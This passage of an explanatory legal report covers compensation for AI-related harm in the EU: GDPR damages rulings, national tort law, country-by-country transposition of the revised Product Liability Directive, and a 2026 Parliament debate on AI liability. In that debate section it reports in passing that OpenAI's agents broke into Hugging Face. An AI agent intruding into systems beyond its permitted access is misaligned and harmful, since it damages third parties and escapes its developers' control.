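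In 2023, the Court of Justice decided in *Österreichische Post* (C-300/21) that a person can claim compensation for a breach only if they suffered damage, although the damage need not reach any minimum level of seriousness. Later that year, in *Krankenversicherung Nordrhein* (C-667/21), it held that the organisation responsible is presumed to be at fault unless it proves otherwise. Distress at being assessed by a machine might therefore qualify as damage if the applicant can prove it. Lost salary is much harder to recover, because she would have to show that a lawful procedure would have got her the job.

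#### National tort law

Tort law is the only one of the three that clearly allows her to sue the tool's provider if the provider did not process her data for its own purposes. It is also the most difficult to use, because she normally has to prove that the provider was careless and that this harmed an interest the law protects. German law, for example, generally compensates purely financial losses only in special cases, such as the breach of a statute meant to protect the person harmed.

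It is unsettled whether the AI Act is such a statute. In *Mercedes-Benz Group* (C-100/21), a 2023 case about diesel emissions, the Court of Justice held that EU rules on approving cars also protect individual buyers, so member states must give buyers a right to compensation from the manufacturer. An applicant could argue that the AI Act's data rules protect her in the same way, since they expressly deal with discrimination. But the Court relied partly on the certificate of conformity that a manufacturer issues for each car, which creates a direct link with the buyer. A job applicant buys nothing and never sees the provider's declaration of conformity. She also cannot rely on the Act's data rules before December 2027.

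### Which countries have adopted the new rules

The revised law is a directive, so each member state has to write it into national law. At least four had done so by 5 December 2026, four days before the deadline. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), an overview by the law firm Covington updated in August 2026, lists Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania. Germany's parliament then passed its law on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) describes it as the first comprehensive revision of German product liability law since 1989.

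Other countries will be late. Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) reports that a committee of the Swedish parliament backed a new product liability law on 19 November, proposed to take effect on 1 January 2027. In Austria, the consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

By August, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands and Slovakia had published bills to transpose the new Product Liability Directive, and some may have passed them since. In June, Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted 13 countries without significant public progress. These included France, Poland and Spain, as well as Cyprus and Lithuania, which have since made progress.

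A delay in passing the new law can hurt victims, because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. If a patient's country has no new law yet, the court must interpret the existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but it cannot apply Article 10 directly against the manufacturer. The patient might instead claim compensation from the state for its failure to act on time, which would mean a second lawsuit.

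The national texts also differ, although Article 3 forbids stricter or more lenient rules unless the directive allows them. The differences below come from the two law firms' overviews, and several are in bills that parliaments could still change.

| Country | Notable difference |
|---|---|
| Finland | No development risk defence. Proof need only be difficult, not "excessively" difficult, for the court to presume a defect or causal link |
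| Sweden | Same change to the difficulty test, but keeps the development risk defence |
| Denmark | Distributors are also liable unless they prove that they were not at fault |
| Hungary | Keeps the development risk defence but limits it for medicines |
| Netherlands | No express requirement that psychological harm be medically recognised |
| Germany and Slovakia | No special rule letting a manufacturer waive its right to recover money from a small software supplier |

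The directive expressly lets countries restrict the development risk defence but contains no similar permission to drop the word "excessive", so manufacturers may challenge the Finnish and Swedish wording. The change could matter a good deal to the melanoma patient, whose case would be easier to begin in Helsinki than in Berlin. The European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions because it fears that inconsistent rules will fragment the single market and encourage lawsuits.

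### The 2026 debate about new liability rules

Calls for a separate AI liability law returned in autumn 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in the European Parliament on 22 October. Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal of the 2022 proposal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring it back. Kim van Sparrentak of the Greens wanted a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. She argued that nobody calls a phone charger innovative if it explodes, and that its manufacturer has to pay.

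Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who had led Parliament's work on the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, opposed more regulation. In her view, the Act already provides a full rulebook, parts of which do not apply yet. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen had also said at a summit in Dublin that the Act was sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents, according to Jahangir. But Risto Uuk told Jahangir that Axel Voss, also from the centre-right, was among the members who saw gaps in the law.

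Van Sparrentak's comparison describes the new product rules better than it supports the case for another law. From 9 December, a manufacturer whose AI product injures someone is liable in much the same way as the maker of a phone charger. The break-in at Hugging Face shows two gaps in these rules. Hugging Face cannot claim under the directive because it is a company, and agents that a developer is still testing may not count as a product on the market. Van Sparrentak's demand to cover testing responds to the second problem.

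Kokalari's answer addresses prevention but not compensation. There is still a reasonable case for waiting to draft a new law, because no court has applied the revised directive yet and lawmakers would have to guess which claims fail. The Commission has to evaluate the directive by 9 December 2030. The opposing argument is that lawmakers already know of some claims that the directive excludes, however well it works.

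Discrimination is one of them, but the proposals reported from the debate were mainly about powerful models and their developers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated an even narrower liability framework, for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Such a law might compensate the next victim of an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but the rejected applicant would need something closer to the disclosure rules of the withdrawn directive.
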